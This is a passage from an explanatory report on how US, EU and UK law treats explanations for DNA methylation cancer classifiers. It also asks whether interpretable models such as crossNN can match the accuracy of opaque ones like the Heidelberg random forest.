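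The explanation could then raise regulatory questions that the classifier does not. Developers have a motive to add a written explanation, since written reasoning helped the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. But a language model can write a convincing reason that is unrelated to the forest's votes, so a manufacturer would need evidence about the explanation as well as the classifier's score.

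The discussion paper creates no duties for now. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the paper contains 26 questions, on topics that include assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026.

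### Tests that the FDA does not review

Many genomic classifiers are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses, so American laboratories can offer them without FDA clearance. The FDA maintained for decades that these tests were devices, but mostly chose not to enforce device law against them. In May 2024, it issued a rule to phase out that policy over four years. The rule would have made laboratories meet device requirements for many of their tests, whether or not doctors could check the results.

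The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology challenged the rule in court. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, while the device statute covers physical products. He also noted that Congress had set up a separate system for regulating laboratories. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

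A classifier that a laboratory develops and runs itself is exempt whether it is opaque or interpretable, because explainability played no part in the ruling. The ruling also leaves little room for the FDA's approach in 2007, when the agency wanted to review certain laboratory tests because users could not verify the results.

The law is less clear for software that a laboratory obtains from someone else. A US hospital that runs the Heidelberg classifier may do its own array work and validation, but researchers in Germany trained the model and a company sells it. The judge ruled on tests that laboratories provide as a service, so his decision does not settle how the FDA may treat a company that sells diagnostic software to many hospitals.

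Some experts want Congress to act on models that hospitals build for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed separate rules for AI developed and used in academic medical centers. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

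Laboratories must also follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services enforces. A laboratory that develops its own test has to establish the test's analytical validity, which includes its accuracy, its precision, the smallest amount it can detect and the substances that interfere with it. The federal rules do not require the laboratory to prove clinical validity before offering the test, although New York State reviews many such tests before laboratories may use them on patients there.

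Federal laboratory law does not require reasons for a classifier's result, but it gives doctors some help in interpreting it. On request, a laboratory must tell the doctors who use it which methods it uses, how well they perform and what might affect the interpretation of a result. A laboratory doing complex tests must also have a clinical consultant who can advise on what a result means. A doctor who doubts a methylation score can therefore ask the consultant, who might suggest a further test but may know no more than the doctor about why the classifier gave that score.

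## What do European and British rules require?

European Union law comes closer than American law to requiring explanations. From August 2028, a company that sells a cancer classifier in the EU will have to make it transparent enough for hospitals to interpret its results. The company will not have to use an interpretable model, and the requirement will not apply to most classifiers that a hospital builds for its own patients. Patients have a separate right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it probably doesn't apply when a pathologist has weighed the evidence and signed the diagnosis. Britain has principles on explanation for medical AI but no binding rule.

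### How diagnostics law treats a classifier

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), usually called the IVDR, regulates tests on samples from the body. It covers software as well as reagents and instruments, so a program that identifies a tumour type from methylation data can be a diagnostic device in its own right.

The IVDR has four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Class C includes devices for the "screening, diagnosis, or staging of cancer", so it covers a genomic cancer classifier whether the model is a random forest or a table of points. A model that predicts outcome instead of tumour type would probably be in class C too, because the class also covers tests for managing patients with a life-threatening disease.

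The manufacturer of a class C device cannot approve it alone. It needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical documentation, including the performance evaluation, which has to cover three things:

- Scientific validity is the link between what the test measures and a disease or bodily state.
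- Analytical performance is how well the test measures it, which corresponds to analytical validity.
- Clinical performance is how well the results match the patient's actual condition, which corresponds to clinical validity.

Scientific validity comes closest of the three to an explanation. It is simple to show for a single marker, such as a *BRAF* mutation in a tumour type known to carry it. For a methylation classifier, a manufacturer could cite the published evidence that tumour types differ in their methylation patterns, and the WHO classification that relies on it. That argument is weaker for the Heidelberg classes that are defined only by a cluster in the methylation data. In either case, the manufacturer shows that the inputs can carry information about the disease, but not that the model uses them as an expert would expect.

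The instructions for use must also state the principle of the test and the mathematical approach used to calculate the result. A manufacturer could probably meet this requirement by stating that the test uses a random forest and converts its votes into probabilities with logistic regression. A pathologist would then know what kind of calculation produced a score of 0.94, but not why a particular tumour received that score.

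### Tests that a hospital makes for itself

Many European laboratories build their own classifiers, and Article 5(5) of the IVDR exempts them from most of the regulation if they meet certain conditions. The health institution must make and use the test itself, and must not transfer it to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. Its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189, the international quality standard for medical laboratories, or with the national equivalent. The institution must also publish a declaration about the test, review its experience of using the test on patients and correct any faults it finds.

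An exempt test doesn't need review by a notified body, but it must still meet the IVDR's general safety and performance requirements. A hospital that writes its own software must therefore still validate it.

From December 31, 2030, the institution will also have to justify why an equivalent device on the market cannot meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. This could be a serious obstacle for a hospital whose classifier covers the same brain tumours as a commercial one. If only the hospital's model were interpretable, the hospital might argue that its patients need the explanations. But the condition is about patients' needs and performance, so the hospital's case would be much stronger if it could show that the explanations led to fewer wrong diagnoses. The experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume that they would.

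The exemption fits a model that one hospital trains and runs, but not a classifier that a company sells to many hospitals, because the company transfers the product to other legal entities. A hospital that downloads a published model and adapts it is a less clear case. It could claim to be the maker of the adapted test, but it would then be responsible for a model that other people trained, on patients it may know little about.

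### When the AI Act applies as well

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it calls high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a classifier is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the IVDR, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. A commercial cancer classifier in class C meets both conditions, as do the vast majority of AI-based diagnostics, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

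The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025) gives official guidance on how the two laws fit together. According to a summary by Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the guidance applies the same two conditions and adds that high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under the IVDR.

By that test, a classifier that a hospital makes and uses under the in-house exemption is not high-risk, because no notified body has to review it. The hospital would still have the Act's lighter duties, such as supporting its staff's knowledge of AI. If it lost the exemption after 2030 because a suitable commercial test existed, a notified body would have to review its classifier, which would then be high-risk.

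Interpretability doesn't change any of this. The AI Act has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that doctors can check. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes only those that follow rules written entirely by people. If a developer learned the points in a glioma scoring table from patient data, the table would still be an AI system, even if a pathologist could add up the points by hand. The table might fall outside the Act if a committee of experts had chosen the points instead.

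### What hospitals must be able to understand

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, so here the duty is owed to the hospital, not the patient. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The table applies some provisions of both articles to a methylation classifier.

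| What the AI Act asks for | What it could mean for a methylation classifier |
|---|---|
| The level of accuracy, with the measures used (Article 13) | Accuracy for each class and family, and at the 0.9 threshold |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that create risks (Article 13) | A warning about samples with few tumour cells and about tumour types missing from the reference set |
| The system's ability to provide information that explains its output, "where applicable" (Article 13) | A description of any feature attribution in the product |
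| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" (Article 13) | What a score of 0.7 means, and when to add the scores of related subclasses |
| Overseers who understand the system's limits and stay alert to over-reliance (Article 14) | Training that includes cases the classifier gets wrong |
| Overseers who can disregard or override the output (Article 14) | Software that lets the pathologist report a different diagnosis |

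A manufacturer could meet most of these requirements through transparency, by providing a calibrated score and good instructions. Only one item in the table concerns how the system reached a result, and it is qualified by "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems will be unable to show this. Bektaş and Gönen's rule that developers should build interpretable models therefore goes well beyond the Act.

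A stricter reading of Article 13 would require manufacturers to give some explanation of individual results. A hospital might argue that it can't "interpret" a score without knowing what the score is based on, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one way for overseers to understand an output correctly. The wording doesn't settle whether this reading is correct, and the technical standards that should spell out what it requires in practice are late.

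On either reading, the Act has no specific test of faithfulness, and neither does the FDA's guidance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be correct, so a manufacturer could not claim in them that its explanations show what the model computed if they did not. But a notified body would have to decide how to check such a claim.

Experiments with clinicians support the concern about over-reliance in Article 14. Given the results of Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a manufacturer that only added explanations would have a weak claim to have made oversight effective.

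### Why Article 86 leaves most patients out

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

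The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That annex lists uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services, but not diagnosis. A tumour classifier is high-risk because of Annex I, so a patient who receives a wrong cancer diagnosis cannot use Article 86 to ask how the classifier contributed to it.

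The two annexes can overlap. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that assess risk or set prices for health and life insurance. If an insurer fed a tumour's predicted risk group into such a system, the patient could have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the insurer's decision, but would have no right under that article to an explanation of the diagnosis itself.

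The gap is partly defensible because a patient can ask a doctor, whereas a rejected job applicant may have nobody to ask. But the doctor can pass on only what the manufacturer has disclosed, so a patient's chance of a good answer depends on how strictly notified bodies interpret Article 13.

### The delay, and the argument over double regulation

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including diagnostics, by a year to August 2, 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They did not amend Articles 13, 14 or 86 of the AI Act.

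A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, which may affect public hospitals.

This gives companies an incentive not to update their tumour classifiers. A company that expanded its classifier's coverage after August 2028 as much as the Heidelberg team has since 2018 would probably have to meet the full set of duties, including Article 13, while a competitor that left an outdated model unchanged would not.

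MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, had wanted more than a delay. It wanted manufacturers to meet any AI requirements through the existing device regulations alone. Its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that those regulations are already rigorous, and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar" but makes compliance more complicated and could slow patients' access to new products.

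The European Parliament supported that approach for all regulated products. The final text applies it only to machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). MedTech Europe attributes the industrial exemption to sustained pressure from Germany.

The objection is strongest where the two laws require the same thing, such as a quality management system or technical documentation. It is less convincing on explanation. The IVDR requires performance data and a description of the calculation, but it has no equivalent to Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers helping people notice when they are relying too much on a system and overrule its results. The AI Act therefore requires more in this respect, though it is not yet clear how much more.

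Under the Omnibus, the Commission must adopt rules by August 2, 2027 that specify where manufacturers can drop some AI Act duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 13 and 14. The Commission could plausibly find that the IVDR's rules on instructions for use cover much of Article 13, but it would have more trouble finding an equivalent for Article 14.

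The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", so that software used only for purposes such as user assistance no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health. This does not affect the classifier, because the classifier is itself the product. But a company might argue that a separate language model that writes reasons for the classifier's score only assists the user. That claim would be hard to defend if a false reason could persuade a pathologist to accept a wrong diagnosis.

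The larger dispute has moved to the device regulations. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising them. According to Taylor Wessing, the revision would make device law the primary framework for medical devices and diagnostics and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Reacting to the Omnibus agreement, MedTech Europe (2026) said the revision was still under way in June and that the group would keep pressing its case in that process.

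If the EU treated diagnostics as it has just treated machinery, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. A similar obligation for diagnostics would preserve the duty to make results interpretable. Without one, manufacturers would face little more than the IVDR's present demands.

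### A right to know how an automated decision was made

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, whatever product is involved. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear how much information that meant. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a mobile phone contract.

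A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna that referred the case, the information she received actually suggested her credit was good.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the firm should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that she could check the information. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

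The judges found that the customer has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot simply hand over a complex formula or list every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can it refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

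With the words "actually applied", the ruling comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the IVDR or the AI Act. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough if the firm had done something else. The judges also held that, if the Vienna court confirms a difference between the result the firm communicated and its actual assessment, the right covers an explanation of that difference.

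However, the ruling sets no technical test, and the person who receives an explanation may be unable to check it. Companies can also object that the details are trade secrets. If they do, they must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). National law can't make a blanket exception to the right for trade secrets.

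For the invented glioma report from the first section, a printout of 10,000 CpG sites and thousands of decision trees would be too complex to satisfy the ruling. The sentence about CpG islands would also fail because, although short and clear, it would not describe what the classifier did. The engineer's experiment would come closer to what the judges had in mind, because it showed which changes in the data would have lowered the score. The laboratory would again have to vary related sites together, or the patient might wrongly conclude that none of her data mattered.

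### Does the right survive a pathologist's signature?

The right to this information is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A cancer diagnosis surely affects a patient significantly, but it is less clear whether a diagnosis that a pathologist signs still counts as solely automated.

In most cases, a pathologist probably makes the decision, using the classifier's score as part of the evidence. Capper and colleagues, for example, check the score against other tests and sometimes overrule it.

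But a signature alone may not be enough. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. European data protection authorities likewise say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, and that a decision still counts as automated if a person routinely applies a computer's result without any real influence on it.

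A patient would therefore have the best argument against a laboratory that reports the classifier's diagnosis for every score above 0.9 without considering other evidence. The argument would also have some force for the few tumour types that a pathologist cannot fully diagnose without a methylation result, although the pathologist still decides whether the sample was adequate and whether the result fits the patient. The SCHUFA case was also about whether a company would enter into a contract, so a court might not extend its reasoning to a diagnosis that doctors discuss before treatment.

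Article 22 generally forbids solely automated decisions based on health or genetic data, unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. A hospital whose pathologists approved scores without really reviewing them might therefore be breaking the law, even if it explained every score. This gives hospitals a strong reason to make the pathologist's review meaningful, but the decision is then no longer solely automated, so the patient loses the right to the explanation.

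Article 15 also entitles patients to a copy of the personal data that a hospital holds about them, whether or not a decision was automated. The court has applied this right to medical records and to data that an organisation generates itself. A patient could use it to obtain the classifier's score and, most likely, the list of candidate classes. A second pathologist would understand these even if the patient did not.

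These rules may change too. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reported in mid-2026 that a separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still pending.

### Britain's position

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates many AI products as medical devices or in vitro diagnostics, according to its *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device* (2023). On matters specific to AI, the MHRA has relied on guidance, which Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* describes as "principles, not laws (for now)". It developed most of these principles with the American and Canadian regulators. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a manufacturer can face different rules there than in Great Britain.

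The MHRA's most detailed discussion of the subject is *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report on an online workshop held in March 2025. In the AI Airlock programme, the regulator and companies examine the problems that real products raise. The report says it is not formal policy, so a manufacturer can't treat it as a list of requirements.

It takes its definition of explainability from a British and American standard on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices: presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, with the weight of each factor where possible. If a system is too opaque for that, the manufacturer should justify the opacity and reduce the resulting risks in other ways. This would allow a random forest with thousands of trees, if its manufacturer could justify the choice.

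The participants thought that developers, regulators, clinicians and patients need different explanations, and recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for each group. They wanted summaries, with more detail on request. They warned that too much detail can reduce confidence and that too little can lead to blind trust.

The workshop's main example was OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts information from the patient's records, and a second matches the patient to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. A clinician can follow the steps and see whether the system has missed something in the record. Participants considered this useful but pointed out that the record may not include a patient's preferences and social circumstances. A methylation classifier offers no such steps, because a clinician would not recognise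 anything between the beta values and the score as a stage of reasoning.

The report is divided on post-hoc explanations. It warns that many methods add another layer of interpretation, which can itself cause mistakes, without opening the black box. But it also says SHAP can give regulators confidence that decisions rest on "real data rather than guesses". The microbiome classifier also started from real data, and it shows why that confidence could be misplaced.

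British policy is changing, though not towards a specific duty to explain. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on September 10. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), its central conclusion is that regulation should become more proportionate, follow products throughout their use and involve the whole health system. The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on October 6.

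The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. The UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* describes broad public support for AI in healthcare, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and transparency about when and how AI is used in a person's care. A hospital could meet the transparency condition by telling patients that a classifier contributed to their diagnosis. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026) reports that some respondents to the call for evidence also asked for explainability. It says the resulting recommendations cover user-centred design and transparency for device users.

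UK data protection law gives patients a right similar to the EU one, with a similar limit. Since a reform in 2025, the UK's rules on automated decisions apply only when there was no meaningful human involvement, so a pathologist's genuine review would normally take a diagnosis outside them. British courts may take the ruling in C-203/22 into account, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK left the EU.

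The next British guidance on diagnostics may focus more on performance than on explanation. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), which reports on the second phase of the AI Airlock, recommends specific guidance on evaluating the performance of AI-powered in vitro diagnostics. The Department of Health and Social Care is funding the Airlock at £1.2 million a year until 2029, partly to turn its findings into such guidance. For now, a company that wants to sell a methylation classifier to British hospitals must decide for itself how much of the model's reasoning to show, subject to the NHS's clinical safety standards.

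## Can a genomic classifier be understandable from the start without losing accuracy?

A company could avoid having to explain an opaque classifier by selling one that people can read directly. Results from brain tumours suggest that such a model need not be less accurate, although many developers believe it would be. The main example is crossNN, the single-layer methylation classifier mentioned in the first section. Its score for each tumour class is little more than a weighted sum, and on 2,090 tumours it was right slightly more often than two more complex classifiers. However, each sum can have 366,263 terms, so people may not be able to understand it.

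### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. A model that matches 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

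Even a perfect imitation can mislead, because it may reach the same results from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not have used race, since age and criminal history both correlate with race.

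This argument is strongest against explanations that claim to describe the whole model. It is weaker against a limited, tested statement, such as the engineer's finding in the first section that replacing 200 sites lowered the score to 0.35. That finding is true even though it leaves out most of what the classifier does.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well in one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by using the results to find and fix errors in the data. In such a project, an interpretable model may end up more accurate than a black box.

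*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems don't fit such models. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This conflicts with Rudin's position only where the opaque model performs better, because her main proposal is that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

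A measured accuracy gap may also be due more to developers investing too little in the interpretable model than to the limits of such models. *Stop comparing spells* argues that this is often the case, using the hypothetical example of an interpretable model that catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that catches 85%. Rudin accepts that the investment can be large, since interpretable models often take more computing and expert knowledge to build.

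Rudin's examples don't show whether a methylation classifier can be understandable from the start without losing accuracy, because they use inputs such as age. Anyone knows what an age of 19 means, but not everyone knows what a beta value at one CpG site means.

### How crossNN calculates a score

Yuan and colleagues designed crossNN mainly for nanopore sequencing, which reads DNA and its methylation together. A quick run can give a result during surgery, but it covers only a small, random selection of CpG sites. An ordinary random forest needs the same sites every time, so the group had previously trained a new forest for each patient on whichever sites the run covered. This was slow and gave every patient a different model.

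crossNN instead gives every site one of three values:

- 1 if the site is methylated (a beta value above 0.6)
- −1 if it is unmethylated (0.6 or below)
- 0 if the data do not include it

A missing site has the value 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. If unmethylated sites also had the value 0, the model could not distinguish them from missing ones.

A deep neural network passes its inputs through layers of hidden units, where the effect of one site can depend on many others. crossNN has no hidden units. Each site connects directly to each of the 91 classes, and the score for class *c* starts as a weighted sum:

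z_c = w_c1 x₁ + w_c2 x₂ + … + w_cn x_n

Here x is a site's value and w is its weight for that class. The model rescales these sums and then converts them into scores that add up to 1, as the Heidelberg classifier's second model does.

The following example has four sites, two classes and invented weights, and leaves out the rescaling.

| Site | Beta value | x | Weight for oligodendroglioma | Weight for astrocytoma |
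|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Missing | 0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.55 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Oligodendroglioma: 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.3 = 1.0

Astrocytoma: 0.2 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.1

Score for oligodendroglioma: e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^−0.1) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.90) = 0.75

Anyone can redo this sum and see what would change it. If the beta value at site 4 were 0.65, its x would become 1 and the score would rise to 0.87. A small difference in the measurement can change the score when it crosses the 0.6 threshold.

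Even here, a list of the largest weights would be misleading. Site 3 has the largest weight for oligodendroglioma but had no effect on this patient's score. Site 1 contributes most to the oligodendroglioma sum, but site 2 does more to separate the two diagnoses because it raises one sum by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.4. To explain why a tumour is one type and not another, a laboratory has to compare the weights for both types.

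To prepare the model for missing data, Yuan and colleagues hid a random 99.75% of the sites each time a sample came up in training, leaving about 916 of the 366,263. They chose this rate from several by cross-validation and went through the training data 1,000 times.

Any given site was visible only about once in 400 times, so a model that relied on a few sites would usually have seen none of them. Training of this kind should spread the weight over many sites, which makes the classifier robust but also means that a short list of sites can't explain its output.

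### How it compares with more complex models

Yuan and colleagues tested crossNN on 2,090 brain tumours that it had not been trained on, covering 62 tumour types. They compared it with the forests retrained for each patient and with Sturgeon, a deep neural network for nanopore data. All three used the same reference tumours for training. The comparison did not include the Heidelberg classifier itself.

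The table combines the published figures for three kinds of array (1,297 tumours) and four kinds of sequencing (793 tumours). A result counts as correct if the tumour family is right. Precision is the share of results above the cutoff that are correct.

| | crossNN | Sturgeon | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, arrays | 96.5% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| Correct, sequencing | 94.2% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
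| Correct and above the cutoff, arrays | 91% | 91% | 97% |
| Correct and above the cutoff, sequencing | 89% | 78% | 72% |
| Precision, all tumours | 99.1% | 96.3% | 97.9% |

Overall, crossNN classified 1,998 tumours correctly, the random forests 1,977 and Sturgeon 1,954. crossNN's advantage came entirely from sequencing data. On the newest array, it classified 97% of tumours correctly, while Sturgeon classified all 133 correctly.

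Yuan and colleagues give the random forests an overall precision of 94.7%, which can't be right, because the forests had a precision of at least 97.1% on each of the seven platforms. The 97.9% in the table comes from combining those seven figures. crossNN is still more precise, but by about one percentage point instead of four.

The rows that involve cutoffs probably favour crossNN too. Its developers chose its cutoffs (0.4 for arrays and 0.2 for sequencing) using the same 2,090 tumours, but took the cutoffs for the other two from earlier publications. The table uses the lower of Sturgeon's two published cutoffs, 0.8. At the higher one, 0.95, its precision rises to 97.8%, but the share of tumours with a correct result above the cutoff falls from 86% to 76%.

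Cutoffs also explain much of crossNN's worst apparent loss, which was to the random forests on arrays. Above the cutoff, the forests gave about 1,250 correct results and 34 wrong ones, while crossNN gave about 1,180 correct and 7 wrong. A laboratory could get more answers from crossNN by lowering the cutoff and accepting more errors.

Being able to redo the sum doesn't make the score easier to interpret. The cutoff for crossNN on an array is 0.4, while the Heidelberg classifier's is 0.9. Retraining the model can also change the cutoff. Yuan and colleagues used 0.3 for arrays in a version that covers many cancers, whereas *DNA methylation profiling enables subclassification of mucinous ovarian carcinoma* describes a retrained version with a cutoff of 0.6. A pathologist who has learned how to interpret a score of 0.5 in one version would have to relearn it for the next.

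Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Nanopore-based DNA methylation profiling for rapid molecular classification of NOS/NEC CNS tumors*, report a less favourable result from three Chinese centres. They ran Sturgeon, NanoDx and a random forest on 34 tumours that routine tests had not fully classified. *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors* (Ferreyra Vega, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) states that NanoDx runs crossNN. Sturgeon reached its cutoff in 29 tumours, NanoDx in 16 and the random forest in 9.

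These counts show how often each program gave a confident answer, not how often it was right. Sturgeon gave one tumour a score of 0.98 for the wrong class, because the tumour belonged to a newly described type that none of the three programs covered. But whenever two programs reached their cutoffs, they agreed, so many of Sturgeon's extra answers may be correct. A laboratory that used only crossNN would have had no confident result for 18 of these difficult tumours.

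The review *Neurooncology* describes another simple model, MethyLYZR, which uses naive Bayes to add up the evidence from each site as if the sites were independent. With tumour classes merged into broader groups, it was 94.5% accurate across 75 runs from 51 patients, using only the first 15 minutes of sequencing. The review reports that it outperformed more complex methods when data were sparse, though it was reliable mainly in samples with at least 60–70% tumour cells.

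These results support Rudin for brain tumours. Brain tumour classes seem to differ at so many sites that adding up the differences is usually enough to tell them apart. There is less evidence for other cancers. Yuan and colleagues' wider version covers 178 tumour types. It named the right family for 88% of 5,379 cases, but only 69% had a correct result above the cutoff. It did worse on carcinomas than on brain tumours, and often confused two kinds of kidney cancer. They did not test a deep network on the same cases, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

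### What people can learn from 33 million weights

The crossNN model has 366,263 weights for each of 91 classes, or about 33 million in all. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once. A pathologist can look up any weight in crossNN but can't keep the whole model in mind, though they could do so with the three rules about arrests.

The contributions of individual sites in crossNN are the calculation itself, so a list of them is faithful to the model without a second method. They can also be added together. The invented glioma report in the first section claimed that its result was "based on" CpG islands. A laboratory with a model like crossNN could check that claim by adding up the contributions of all the sites in those islands and comparing the total with that of the remaining sites.

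*No silver bullet* argues that people can't generally find good explanations just by inspecting an interpretable model. It argues that explanations should be both correct and irreducible, meaning that the named inputs guarantee the result and all of them are needed. In the four-site example, sites 1 and 2 meet this standard. As long as they keep their values and site 3 stays missing, the classifier predicts oligodendroglioma whatever the value of site 4, and neither site alone guarantees this. For a weighted sum, software can find such a set by ranking the contributions, but for a real tumour the set might contain thousands of sites.

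Yuan and colleagues used the weights mainly to study tumour biology. One subtype of medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour, has an overactive chain of molecular signals called the Wnt pathway. A disproportionate number of the heavily weighted sites for that subtype were in Wnt genes. For a rare tumour with changes in the gene *MN1*, important sites lay inside the gene *MUM1*, whose activity was already a known marker of that tumour.

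These findings make the weights more plausible, but they don't show how much any one gene matters to the disease. Training spreads weight among neighbouring sites, so a site can have a small weight and still be closely tied to the tumour's biology.

The weights also can't reveal a problem with the earlier coding step. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a single cutoff of 0.6 may bias results for tumours with unusually high or low overall methylation, such as gliomas with an *IDH* mutation. Checking every term of the sum would not detect this bias, because the arithmetic would still be correct.

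### Tracing the Heidelberg classifier's choices

Researchers can learn something similar about a model that wasn't designed to be readable. In *Explainable artificial intelligence of DNA methylation-based brain tumor diagnostics*, Benfatto and colleagues (2025) counted how often the decision trees in the Heidelberg random forest used each site to separate each tumour class. According to the review *Neurooncology*, the model relied mostly on a fairly small subset of sites.

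The sites lay in regions of very different sizes. Some were in enhancers, short stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, and others were in CpG islands or long stretches of tightly packed DNA. Benfatto and colleagues also found that many different genes could distinguish the same tumour class. They think this redundancy explains why the classifier is robust, since it can lose some signals and still use others.

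Anyone can explore these counts through a web tool. The counts describe how the forest treats a class, whereas crossNN's contributions also add up to one patient's score. They cover only the trees, not the second model that turns votes into probabilities. *Neurooncology* notes that the method depends on the structure of a random forest and may not work for deep networks, and that its output may be too complex for routine diagnosis.

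Counts of this kind can still give researchers testable predictions. Maas and colleagues used them to link the classifier's meningioma classes to macrophages, then took separate samples from macrophage-rich and macrophage-poor areas of the same tumours. In one tumour, the two areas received different classes, each with a score of at least 0.9. The macrophage-poor area had also lost part of chromosome 1, so immune cells may not account for the whole difference. In 8 of 29 other tumours, only one of the two areas scored above 0.9. A pathologist could use this finding to decide where to take a sample without reading any of the classifier's trees.

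### Models with fewer inputs

A developer who wants a model that people can hold in mind has to limit its size. Rudin describes a way to do this by minimising a total:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms in the model

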